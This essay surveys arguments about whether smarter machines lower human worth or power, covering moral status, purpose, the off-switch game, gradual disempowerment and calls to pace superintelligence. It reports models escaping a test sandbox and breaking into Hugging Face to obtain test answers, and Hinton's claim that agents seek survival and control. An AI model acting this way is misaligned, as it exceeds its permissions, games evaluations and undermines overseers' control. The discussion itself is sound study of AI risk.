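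In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark noted that people have built their identity on being *Homo sapiens*, the smartest creatures around. Because he expected smarter machines to humble them, he suggested that they rename themselves *Homo sentiens*, after sentience, the ability to have experiences. Tegmark argued that a universe in which nobody experienced anything would have no meaning or purpose, however much intelligence it contained. But he also suspects that consciousness is the way information feels when it is processed in certain complex ways, whatever material does the processing. If so, a machine could also be conscious, and sentience would not necessarily set humans apart from machines.

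The Mint columnist calls it "presumptuous" of Safranski to assume that AI can never become conscious, given how little anyone knows about consciousness, and the public is already divided on the question. He nevertheless thinks the flaw is not fatal, because Safranski's contribution is reassurance. But reassurance that depends on a guess about engineering is weak. A better reason to think the argument would survive a conscious machine is that worth isn't a fixed stock divided among conscious beings. If a machine became conscious, a child's toothache would matter as much as it does today. People would no longer be the only beings with both advanced intelligence and feelings, but that would be a loss only to those who had taken comfort in it.

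A more serious problem for accounts that base human worth on consciousness is that some beings may have more experience than others. If experience gives people their worth, someone will ask why a being with far more of it, or far richer experience, shouldn't have more worth.

### Being human

Others hold that people have worth simply because they are human. This view covers newborn babies and people in comas without making exceptions for them, and no machine can qualify, whatever it learns to do. The philosopher Peter Singer calls favoring our own species "speciesism," by analogy with racism. He argues that a species is a biological group, and that membership in a biological group is not in itself a reason to count for more. James Rachels thought that Darwin had removed the old grounds for believing otherwise. Christians can answer that God gave the species its standing, but those who don't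 appeal to God need another answer.

In *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006 after his death, Bernard Williams argued that people's concern for their own kind is a loyalty that does not depend on any cosmic ranking of species. He imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens who understand humans better than humans understand themselves, and who conclude for good reasons that the universe would be better off without humans. At that point, Williams wrote, only one question would seem to be left: "Which side are you on?" Peter Singer objected that people ask the same question in wars and ethnic conflicts when they want someone to stop thinking about who is right.

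Williams's appeal to loyalty would hold however capable machines became, and whether or not they were conscious. But it gives only humans a reason to side with humans, and a conscious machine with loyalties of its own could reason the same way. It also leaves open whether people have worth apart from one another's concern, and believers in equal worth wanted to establish that they do.

### Could a machine count for more than a person?

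Philosophers discuss these questions under the heading of moral status. The bioethics paper *The ethics of killing human/great-ape chimeras for their organs* adopts Frances Kamm's definition, under which a being has moral status if it can give us reason, in its own right and for its own sake, to help it or not to destroy it. Persons are a subset of these beings, and philosophers usually identify them by a cluster of capacities such as rationality, self-awareness, moral agency and language. Most people accept at least these two levels of moral status, with mice on the lower one and themselves on the higher. The dispute is over whether there could be a third.

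Not every superhuman ability would give someone a greater claim on others. *Weak transhumanism*, a paper on human enhancement, gives the example of a person who can run at 100 miles an hour, who would be remarkable but would have no such claim. The argument concerns abilities closer to what makes persons count, such as the ability to feel or to reason about right and wrong.

Suppose a fire traps Ana, a bus driver, in one room and the only copy of an AI in another, and a firefighter can reach only one of them. The AI is conscious, far more intelligent than Ana, and wants to go on existing. The Vatican departments would save Ana, since they regard AI as a tool and never as a person. Safranski and Fuchs would save her too, and would add that such an AI is impossible. Williams could grant that it is possible and still choose Ana because she is a fellow human. Tegmark's *Homo sentiens* doesn't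 settle the choice, because Ana and the AI are both sentient.

Allen Buchanan would treat the two as equals. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), which is about people who use technology to improve their minds, he argued that a person's status depends on a threshold. Anyone who can act on moral reasons and be accountable to others has crossed it, and having more of that capacity adds nothing. Legal adulthood works the same way, since a woman of eighty is not more of an adult than a woman of twenty. If the AI has crossed the threshold, it and Ana have the same status, so the firefighter should toss a coin or go to the nearer room. Buchanan's view explains why Newton's intelligence did not make him anyone's lord. It leaves open why status should jump between mice and people but never again above people. Buchanan replies by asking what capacity would produce another jump, and nobody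 has given a convincing answer.

Nicholas Agar thinks we should expect to be unable to describe a moral status higher than that of persons. In a 2013 paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, he argued that since stones have no moral status, sentient animals have some and persons have more, it is reasonable to infer that something could rank above persons. A mouse can't grasp what moral reasoning is, and people might be equally unable to grasp what gives "post-persons" their higher status. If an AI were a post-person, a firefighter who could save either it or a human should save the AI. Agar worries more about what happens outside emergencies. People experiment on mice for medical benefits, and most think this is permissible. Post-persons might do the same to people and be right to do so. He concludes that it would be wrong to create them. His inference is weak because it rests on only three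 steps, and it is hard to know what could count against a status whose basis no human can understand. Still, his caution requires only that such a status be a real possibility.

Thomas Douglas, writing in *Philosophical Studies* in the same year, also thought that Buchanan had failed to rule out a higher status, but he was less alarmed. He accepted that the existence of enhanced beings might make it permissible to harm ordinary people in more circumstances. But the enhanced beings would be better protected than anyone had been before, so the overall distribution of protection need not be any worse. In the fire, the firefighter would again save the AI, and Ana might reasonably object that the overall distribution doesn't help her. Whether Douglas's reply is comforting depends on whether one is willing to set aside being human and consider all the beings involved impartially, which Williams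 thought people had no obligation to do.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom showed that Ana could lose out on resources or rescue even if nobody outranks her. They noted that many moral intuitions assume facts about human nature that need not hold for minds running on computers, and they distinguished two ways such a mind could have a stronger moral claim than any human. A "super-patient" would have higher moral status. A "super-beneficiary" might have the same status as Ana but would gain far more from the same resources, or from being rescued. Suppose an AI runs a thousand times faster than a human brain, and both it and Ana have forty years left by the clock. Ana would have forty years of experience ahead of her, while the AI would have forty thousand. A firefighter who saves a child before a ninety-year-old man because the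 child has more life ahead already accepts this kind of reasoning.

Buchanan's threshold doesn't block it. Ana is safe only if equal claims to rescue stay equal however much each party stands to gain. Many people who believe in equal worth think they do, which is why they would toss the coin. But they usually make an exception when the difference in gains is large enough, and the difference between forty thousand years and forty is very large.

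*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Shulman and Bostrom fail to distinguish one being that outweighs a person from a great many beings that outweigh people by their numbers. The difference matters for the equal-worth argument. A million machine minds, each with exactly the same claims as one person, would together be owed far more than that person, but this would no more lower the person's worth than the birth of a million babies would. A single mind whose claims always outweighed that person's would be something new to them.

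Shulman and Bostrom don't recommend handing the world over. They warned that failing to respect such beings could be a moral catastrophe, but that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity. They also saw reason for hope when they compared a world in which humans get all the resources with one in which humans get 0.01 per cent and the super-beneficiaries get the rest. If digital minds make the economy grow enormously, that tiny share could be worth far more than everything people own now, and humans might find the second world nearly as good as the first. Most disputes over resources could then be settled at little loss to either side. The firefighter's choice couldn't be settled this way, because saving Ana can't be divided into shares.

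None of these philosophers gives a reason to think that Ana's life is worth less than it was before the AI existed, so it still does not follow that a cleverer machine makes people worth less. But moral status mostly makes a practical difference when claims conflict, and Ana's claim could then lose to the AI's even if her worth had not fallen.

### Self-esteem and purpose

Even people whose equal worth nobody questions can feel useless. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a man in an isolated mountain village who sinks 15 of every 150 basketball shots. His neighbours sink only one in 150, and everyone agrees that he is very good until Jerry West, one of the best professionals of the time, comes along. Nozick argued that people judge how well they do something by comparing themselves with others. Telling the villager that he has the same human dignity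 as West would be true but wouldn't help, because he never doubted his dignity and had lost his pride in his shooting.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers the loss of purpose in a "solved world", where technology can do nearly anything physically possible, nobody is poor, and machines do every job better than people. He calls losing paid work shallow redundancy, and writes that many people would fill the time with hobbies, exercise and children. Under deep redundancy, human effort would no longer be necessary for anything, including these activities. You wouldn't need to go to the gym if a pill made you fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge straight into your brain, and a robot might look after your children better than you do.

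He thinks a good deal would survive, including pleasure, rich experience and activities done for their own sake. People could also set themselves artificial purposes, or meet wishes that only they can meet because someone wants them in particular to do it. For instance, if the wife of Rosenberg's husband with the AI in his glasses wants a present that he chose himself, no machine can supply it, however well it knows her taste. Such purposes depend on people continuing to want these things, and Jackelén's imagined comfort from an AI assistant is a reason to wonder whether they always will.

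The Irish philosopher John Danaher had argued earlier, in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), that most people should welcome the end of most paid work, since much of it is bad for them. But he worried that when machines find the cures and solve the hard problems, human effort will stop making a difference to the outcome, and people will lose much of what they mean by achievement. His answer relies on games. Bernard Suits, a philosopher of sport, had defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand but chooses to use a club. A machine that plays better golf does not remove that obstacle, and the skill she develops and the friends she makes are real.

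Pursuing difficulty for its own sake works well in golf, but less well for someone who spent thirty years trying to cure the disease that killed her sister. She wanted the disease gone, so if a machine finds the cure first she ought to be glad, and probably will be. A game that let her search for the cure again, with the answer hidden, would restore the difficulty but not her reason for facing it. Danaher and Bostrom both accept that something is lost. They disagree with more pessimistic writers mainly about how large a part of a good life it was.

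Their proposals are also for people whose needs the machines already meet. A translator who loses her clients well before that stage loses her purpose without gaining that security, and games won't give her an income. Whether she ever gains it depends on who owns the machines and what the owners choose to do with them.

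## The view that the danger is loss of power, not loss of pride

Writers who fear a loss of power think Copernicus is the wrong comparison. His theory changed what people believed about the sun, but the sun affected them just as it had before. It did not compete with them for work or land, and a farmer who never heard of the theory lost nothing. A capable machine can trade, persuade, give orders to other machines and break into computers, and this can affect people who have never thought about their place in the universe.

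In July 2026, for instance, the AI company OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. They concluded that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the test answers, and broke in. This was a problem whether or not anyone at Hugging Face felt humbled by it.

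Turing spoke of "danger and humiliation", but Freud's successors wrote mostly about the humiliation. The writers in this group think the danger deserves most of the attention.

### Gorillas and babies

The economist Edoardo Campanella (2024) recounts that roughly ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise by chance to the line that led to humans. The two species share almost 98 per cent of their genes, but humans evolved much bigger brains and came to dominate the world gorillas live in. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, coined the name "gorilla problem" for the question of whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are.

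Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* explains that people keep themselves safe from gorillas, elephants and tigers by using tools such as spears and tranquilliser guns, acting in groups, and being cunning. These methods work because people can out-plan the animals, so they would be much less useful against a machine that could out-plan people.

The problem for gorillas is that people decide whether they have a forest to live in. Nothing suggests that they feel humbled by us. Mountain gorillas have recovered to more than a thousand, largely because rangers guard them. If the money for rangers ran out, the gorillas could do nothing about it.

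The comparison with gorillas has two weaknesses. First, an unarmed person is no match for a gorilla, and human dominance came from many generations of shared knowledge, tools and cooperation as well as from big brains. A very intelligent machine with no money, no allies and no access to anything might have little power, although companies are giving their machines access to a great deal. The second weakness is more hopeful. Engineers design their machines and have some say in what they pursue, whereas the gorillas' ancestors had no say in what humans would want.

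Russell's own remedy depends on that difference. In an essay published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, which should make them more deferential. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues had worked out the reasoning in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Suppose a household robot estimates an 80 per cent chance that its owner will like what it is about to do, which would be worth 10 points to her, and a 20 per cent chance that she will hate it, which would be worth −20. If the robot acts without letting her intervene, the average result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4 points. If it lets her switch it off whenever she would hate the result, the bad outcome becomes zero and the average rises to 8. A robot designed to maximise her points therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone. That reason disappears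 if the robot becomes certain that it knows what she wants, and it weakens if she often presses the switch by mistake.

Hinton, who co-wrote the paper on cognitive decentering, doubts that people can keep cleverer machines subordinate. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that smart AI agents would quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control (Fortune, 2025). The reasoning is that almost any goal is easier to reach for an agent that is still running and has more resources. Hinton concluded that developers should stop trying to dominate AI and train it to care about people instead. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said, according to Entrepreneur, though he admitted that he didn't know how anyone could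 build maternal instincts into a machine. He has also described the choice as one between AI mothers and AI assistants, since people can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother" (TechCentral.ie, 2026).

That last remark shows how much he is conceding. A baby controls its mother in the sense that she usually feeds it when it cries, but it doesn't choose where the family lives, and it can't replace her if she does the job badly. Human mothers also evolved their instincts because infants whose parents neglected them tended to die, and no such history has shaped AI. A good mother helps her child grow up and stop needing her, but people might never catch up with a superintelligence.

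So under Hinton's proposal, people would give up power in return for safety. He would probably think this worthwhile if the alternative is extinction. Someone who minds losing control for its own sake would see it as a defeat, though a comfortable one. It would also require a bigger change in how people see themselves than any Freud described, because adults would have to accept the position of infants.

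### Losing power without a fight

Russell and Hinton worry about machines that resist people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation even if no machine ever tried to take it. The position it describes is close to that of Harari's cow, which is fed and housed by markets it cannot understand.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that large institutions serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People steer institutions partly on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also serve people because they depend on them, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a world without it. For example, a customer in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee thanks to farmers, agricultural scientists, lorry drivers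 and baristas, most of whom are mainly looking after themselves. The system responds to her because she has money, which she has mainly because someone needs her work. In the United States, consumers account for around 70 per cent of spending, and workers' share of national income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may differ because it could become the better choice for almost any mental task, including whatever new work people move to. Firms would then have strong reasons to switch. An AI system can work without rest and be copied for the cost of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also pay payroll taxes and must follow safety and minimum wage rules for people, while AI brings few equivalent costs. A firm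 that insisted on close human oversight could lose business to one that didn't. Even before machines take over a profession, students who expect it to happen won't spend ten years learning that profession, and the shortage of trained people then gives employers another reason to use machines.

Early signs might be misleading. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow while machines automate part of the work, then collapse before automation is complete. While wages were rising, workers could reasonably conclude that the pessimists had been wrong.

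A government also needs its people's taxes, their work, their service as soldiers and officials, and their willingness to obey most laws without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian and sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence pushed rulers to give people more say. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd that may include their relatives. The rulers of "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxing their citizens, depend less on their people. They can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and have less reason to listen to anyone else. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and kept order with machines would be in a similar position, and AI surveillance could help it stop protests before they began.

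Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture, meaning a society's beliefs, practices and art. Until now, harmful ideas have needed human believers to spread, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. If machines could keep an idea going on their own, it could survive even after ruining its believers. AI systems could also test thousands of versions of a conspiracy theory to find the one that people pass on most readily.

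Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another moves the problem to the second institution. If a government taxed the AI companies and paid everyone an income, for instance, people living on those payments would no longer have much economic power over the state, and the state would gain a good deal over them. The translator who has lost her clients would have her rent paid but be less able to object to the government paying it. Companies could meanwhile use their growing profits to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

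The result could be what they call relative disempowerment, in which people are richer than before but control very little. It could also be absolute, with people unable to secure food, land or energy in an economy that has little use for them. They think absolute disempowerment could end in extinction. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for preventing gradual disempowerment, and that making each AI system do what its owner intends would not be enough, since every owner might be following the same bad incentives. They suggest starting by measuring, for example, the share of big corporate decisions that AI systems make and the share of popular content that people create.

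Relative disempowerment has almost nothing to do with pride. Kulveit and colleagues point out that few people can get limitless affection, patience and understanding from other humans, but that AI companions can readily supply them. Someone with such companions might feel more valued than his grandparents did and still have less influence on the world than they had.

The argument is well built, but it relies on the claim that institutions serve people mainly because they need them, and some cases don't fit. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and stayed one after oil made it rich, which suggests that rights people already hold can outlast some of the need that produced them. Retired people pay less tax than workers and rarely serve in the army, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions because retired people vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that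 Norway still taxes its people heavily and needs them to work, and that working people defend pensions because they expect to draw one. Neither case shows what happens when hardly anyone is needed, but both suggest that it matters a great deal how well constitutions and voting rights are protected beforehand.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this kind of scenario, challenges another assumption, that AI will keep improving without interruption. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on sudden leaps, but it does require machines to become better than people at nearly everything that gives people leverage. If progress stopped while hospitals still needed nurses and armies still needed soldiers, nurses and soldiers would still have leverage because they could refuse to work.

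Societies can sometimes resist competitive pressure. Employing children is cheap, yet most countries have banned it for most kinds of work. They could do this because a law binds every employer in a market, so a decent factory owner isn't ruined by a less decent one. People who accept the argument about gradual disempowerment therefore tend to want rules that apply to everybody at once.

### Societies that met a stronger one

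These writers look for precedents in meetings between unequal societies more than in the history of science. Kulveit and colleagues use the example of Indigenous cultures in North America today. In some ways these cultures are livelier than ever, because modern tools help artists make more elaborate traditional work and help tribes share knowledge and keep in touch, but they are marginal within the countries that surround them. Human culture might likewise flourish but be marginal in a world where machines make most of what people see and hear.

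An older, much-quoted source is *Proposed Studies on the Implications of Peaceful Space Activities for Human Affairs* (Michael, 1960), a report to NASA from the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. Michael and seven collaborators covered subjects from weather satellites to the attitudes of astronauts. About two of the report's nearly 200 pages dealt with the discovery of life beyond Earth, according to Brookings' *Communications, Technology, and Extraterrestrial Life*. The team considered radio contact the most likely way to find it. They thought the news might draw people together through a sense of the "oneness" of man or, because messages would take so long to travel, "might become simply one of the facts of life".

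Michael's best-remembered passage is a warning from anthropology, often quoted in a stronger form than he gave it. A newsletter for UFO enthusiasts, which Ridge (2006) reproduces in *Brookings Report, 1960*, told readers that "societies sure of their own place have disintegrated when confronted by a superior society". Michael wrote of societies that fell apart when they had to deal with unfamiliar peoples who thought and lived differently, and he did not call the newcomers superior. He added that the societies that survived usually had to change their values, attitudes and behaviour. He also mentioned a speculation that scientists and engineers might take the discovery of superior creatures hardest, because their work is closely tied to mastering nature. Turing had made a similar guess about intellectuals.

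Michael used the warning to recommend research on how peoples and their leaders had behaved when they faced dramatic and unfamiliar events. It is weak evidence about what machine intelligence would do to people, because he did not say how many societies had collapsed and how many had survived.

In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear examined the Crow, who lived on the northern Plains in what is now Montana and Wyoming. They hunted buffalo and defended their territory against the Sioux and others. By the mid-1880s, the buffalo were gone, the Crow were living on a reservation, and the United States government had forbidden war between tribes. Near the end of his life, their chief Plenty Coups told his story to the writer Frank Linderman. He said that when the buffalo went away, the hearts of his people fell to the ground and they could not lift them up again,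 and "after this nothing happened."

Many things had happened, including to Plenty Coups himself, who became a farmer and travelled to Washington to defend Crow land. Lear asks what Plenty Coups could have meant if he was neither depressed nor exaggerating. Lear's answer is that the Crow had understood a good life through hunting and war, so almost anything a person did counted as part of one or the other, or as preparation for them. In battle, a warrior might plant his coup-stick in the ground to mark a line from which he would not retreat. Once there were no battles, he could still push a stick into the earth, but he could no longer mark such a line. A cook was no longer feeding warriors and hunters. Courage had meant courage in war, so young men had no way left to show it. On Lear's reading, nothing happened because the standards by which the Crow had judged events important no longer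 applied to anything.

Lear then asked how anyone could live well after such a loss. As a boy, Plenty Coups had dreamed that the buffalo disappeared into the ground and strange spotted animals took their place, and that a storm flattened a whole forest except for one tree, the home of the chickadee. In Crow stories, the chickadee listens and learns from the successes and failures of others. The elders took the dream to mean that white people would overrun the land and that the Crow should survive by learning as the chickadee does. The Crow allied themselves with the United States and kept part of their homeland, though the government took much of it over the years. Plenty Coups urged the young to get an education. In 1921, at the burial of the Unknown Soldier near Washington, he laid down his war bonnet and a coup-stick.

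Lear calls his attitude radical hope because Plenty Coups trusted that his people would find a good way to live, although neither he nor anyone else could yet say what would make it good. Such hope is more demanding than optimism, which usually comes with some picture of the future. Lear says he is describing what Plenty Coups might have meant and does not claim to know what he thought.

Unlike Freud's and Kulveit's, this account covers the loss of the standards by which people judge themselves. The Crow could lose their way of life without thinking themselves inferior to white Americans, so hurt pride is the wrong description. A doctor whom machines have overtaken might keep her income, her vote and her self-respect, and still find that the skills by which she judged herself a good doctor no longer make someone a good doctor. Adjusting would then mean working out new standards, perhaps without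 knowing at first what they are.

But the Crow case is a poor guide to machine intelligence in several ways. The people who took the land wanted it for themselves and had soldiers to take it. Europeans also brought diseases that killed enormous numbers of people across the Americas. Neither side in any of these encounters was more intelligent than the other. Numbers, weapons, germs, alliances and money decided the outcomes, so these cases can show what loss of power does to people but not whether greater intelligence brings power. Both sides were also human, so they could trade, marry, learn each other's languages and sometimes shame each other, and descendants of the defeated could later go to court. Nobody knows how much of this would be possible with a machine.

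Lear's book also risks making a deliberate dispossession sound like something nobody chose. People decided to break treaties and to let hunters slaughter the buffalo. The role of human decisions is easier to forget with AI, because much of the discussion is about the machines rather than the companies that own them. The strongest party in the next encounter may be a few people with very capable machines.

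Above all, the Crow could not have prevented the United States from existing, but people could still decide not to build a superintelligence, or to take longer over it. Most of this group think the comparison's main lesson is that a society that can see what is coming should try to stop or delay it while it can.

### Slow down or refuse

The most far-reaching public demand of this kind is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The nonprofit released it on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. Their stated concerns include economic obsolescence, disempowerment, and losses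 of freedom, dignity and control, as well as extinction. One published count gives 71,390 signatures.

The signers include people who agree about little else, among them Hinton, Russell, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and an adviser to the Pope on AI. Russell describes the proposal as only a requirement for adequate safety measures, not a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense", according to Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Harari, who also signed, calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary", an objection that, unlike Russell's, would remain even if someone proved the technology safe.

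Alongside the statement, the institute published a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the present situation of unregulated development. Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded from the second figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because some of the other 95 per cent may have had no opinion or wanted only light rules. The 64 per cent is still a clear majority, but the institute campaigns for the ban, which is a reason to look for other polls.

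The ban would leave the gradual route largely open. Machines that fall well short of outperforming all humans could still replace most workers and officials, so on Kulveit and colleagues' account, people would lose influence year by year even if the ban were perfectly enforced.

In July 2026, the week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a much more modest request, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its signatories, 1,171 in one count, included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several founders of Anthropic. They wrote that companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the United States government to support an international effort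 to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder reported that some signers had doubts even about this. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he would rather people had a plan than panicked.

Most of these employees want time to adapt, so people who reject adaptation can support their call for a slowdown but not their reason for it. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, worried in a comment on the letter that AI may progress "far more quickly than societies and states can adapt". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked of giving society time to "harden around these new capability levels", according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

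Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Two things had convinced him. AI had begun to help build its successors, and he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, as bank supervisors sometimes have, and Anthropic committed to doing so. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states as far as possible. Pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training or technical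 progress". He hoped for perhaps an extra year or two, mainly for work on making models safe, and said the time would also let the public deliberate about how people use the technology.

In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because its benefits are so large. He proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. His plan would still let machines reach human level, but more slowly and with people better prepared.

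In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown can suit the company that is ahead. It may still be a good idea, and the company's self-interest matters less if a government sets the limit and outsiders check it. But for people who fear losing power, an agreement among a few companies about everyone's future would already be part of the problem.

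### Resignation and refusal

Eight months before his September essay, Amodei described the arrival of powerful AI as a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Karpf rejects this way of thinking and argues that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable". He thinks technologies develop in the direction the money goes, and that regulation can change that direction.

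Karpf's point applies to most advice about psychological adjustment. Houle tells readers to accept a superior intelligence as if its arrival were settled, but whether it arrives depends partly on what people like his readers do. If legislators all expect superintelligence to come whatever they do, none of them will spend years negotiating a treaty, and it will be more likely to come. Advice to accept it is therefore premature while people may still be able to prevent it.

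Climate politics has had a similar argument. In *Earth in the Balance* (1992), the American politician Al Gore called the belief that people can adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness". He and many campaigners feared that planning for a hotter world would weaken the effort to prevent one. By 2013 he had changed his mind and thought countries had to do both. Some warming was by then unavoidable, and people in low-lying places needed sea walls whatever happened to emissions. The parallel isn't exact, since superintelligence may not come in moderate amounts, as warming can. But schools, courts and workers already have to deal with machines that do much of their work, so some adjustment is needed even if nobody builds more intelligent ones.

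Hinton has signed a call to ban superintelligence, but he also told an audience in Toronto that more powerful AI is inevitable because it is already so useful, as BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports. Campaigning against something is consistent with preparing for the campaign to fail. Hearing about the preparations might make the public less willing to campaign, but this is so far a plausible guess that researchers could test. The employees' letter is some evidence against it, because several of the people most worried about whether society could adapt also asked for a brake on AI development.

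People who want to refuse to build such machines also need to change how they see themselves. They have to believe that a machine could overtake them, a belief that Turing's people with their heads in the sand avoided. They also have to give up some of the pride that Prometheus usually stands for and accept that people might be able to build the most impressive thing in history and choose not to.

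The Amish, a Christian community in North America, give an idea of what this takes. Their church districts decide which technologies to allow, and many let members use a telephone in a shed at the end of the lane but not in the house, where it might replace visiting. They can keep such rules because they broadly agree on the kind of life the rules protect, and because anyone who joins has chosen to accept them. Humanity has no such agreement, and a prohibition on superintelligence would have to bind those who never chose it, including governments that distrust one another.

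A successful refusal wouldn't restore the old situation either, because people would know that they remained the most capable thinkers on Earth only as long as everyone kept to the agreement.

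## The view that people will adapt as they have before

Some people who follow AI closely think people will be startled, complain, and go back to their lives, as they did after electricity and the internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI believes superintelligence is close and that people will get used to it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor believe AI will be a powerful technology that spreads slowly and will not become superintelligent. Both views are reassuring, but they rest on opposite forecasts about machines, so evidence for one does little to support the other.

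### Getting used to a superior machine

Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that living so close to superintelligence was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". The singularity is the supposed moment when machines begin to improve so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who helped popularise the term, predicted that AI would reach human level in about 2029 and that people would merge with computers in about 2045, according to Fortune (2026).

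Altman's main evidence is how quickly amazement fades. People marvelled when AI wrote a beautiful paragraph, and soon they were asking when it would write a beautiful novel. He thinks people can adapt to "almost anything", and that change which looks drastic from a distance will feel manageable because it comes gradually. He expects people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes. He also expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thinks the world will grow rich enough to consider policies it could never afford before. He thinks people will keep one advantage, because they care about each other and "don't care very much about machines". The popularity of AI companions makes that last claim doubtful.

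By 2025, the AI that people had got used to was mostly a chatbot they could close. In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) declared that general AI had already arrived, though nobody will ever be able to name the date. His calm fits Altman's account better than Freud's, but he is one person and he still had his work.

Altman cites as a precedent how people took up new jobs after the Industrial Revolution, which he thinks happened quickly. The economic historian Robert Allen (2009) calculated in *Engels' Pause* that British output per worker rose 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose only 12 per cent. The population adapted, but many handloom weavers died before it did.

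In *Generation AI and the Transformation of Human Being*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026) writes about people born after 2022, who will grow up with AI and intelligent robots and who, in the publisher's words, "will differ fundamentally from us". Children who have never known a world without superior machines will not have to adjust to their arrival. Humanity may well adapt this way in the end, but that offers little to people who are already adults, such as a fifty-year-old translator.

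Stock does not claim that today's adults will find adapting easy. In an extract from the book, *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, he argues that AI would have little reason to compete with people for the Earth, since it does best in a cold vacuum and people already work late into the night building its data centres. He then imagines that if it did want to get rid of people, it could spend a century helping them and running everything they depend on, then switch itself off. Stock doesn't believe in such doomsday scenarios, but this one shows what Altman's picture leaves out, which is that the more comfortably people had adapted, the worse the shutdown would be for them.

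The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to persuade readers everything would be fine when "the default is for everything to be not fine". Altman does say that people must first work out how to make AI do what they want. That is a large condition, because people would have to survive AI in order to adapt to it.

In 2025 Altman wrote that society "adapts quickly". In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Fortune reported him saying that, for the first time in more than a decade, he was looking past superintelligence to "what is the next thing". Around the same time, he wanted society to have time to harden itself against the new capabilities. He may have become less confident that society can adapt quickly, or more impressed by what the models can do.

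### No superior machine to get used to

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a major technology like electricity. They see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think it is a mistake to treat it as a separate species. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and expect more and more of people's work to consist of controlling AI.

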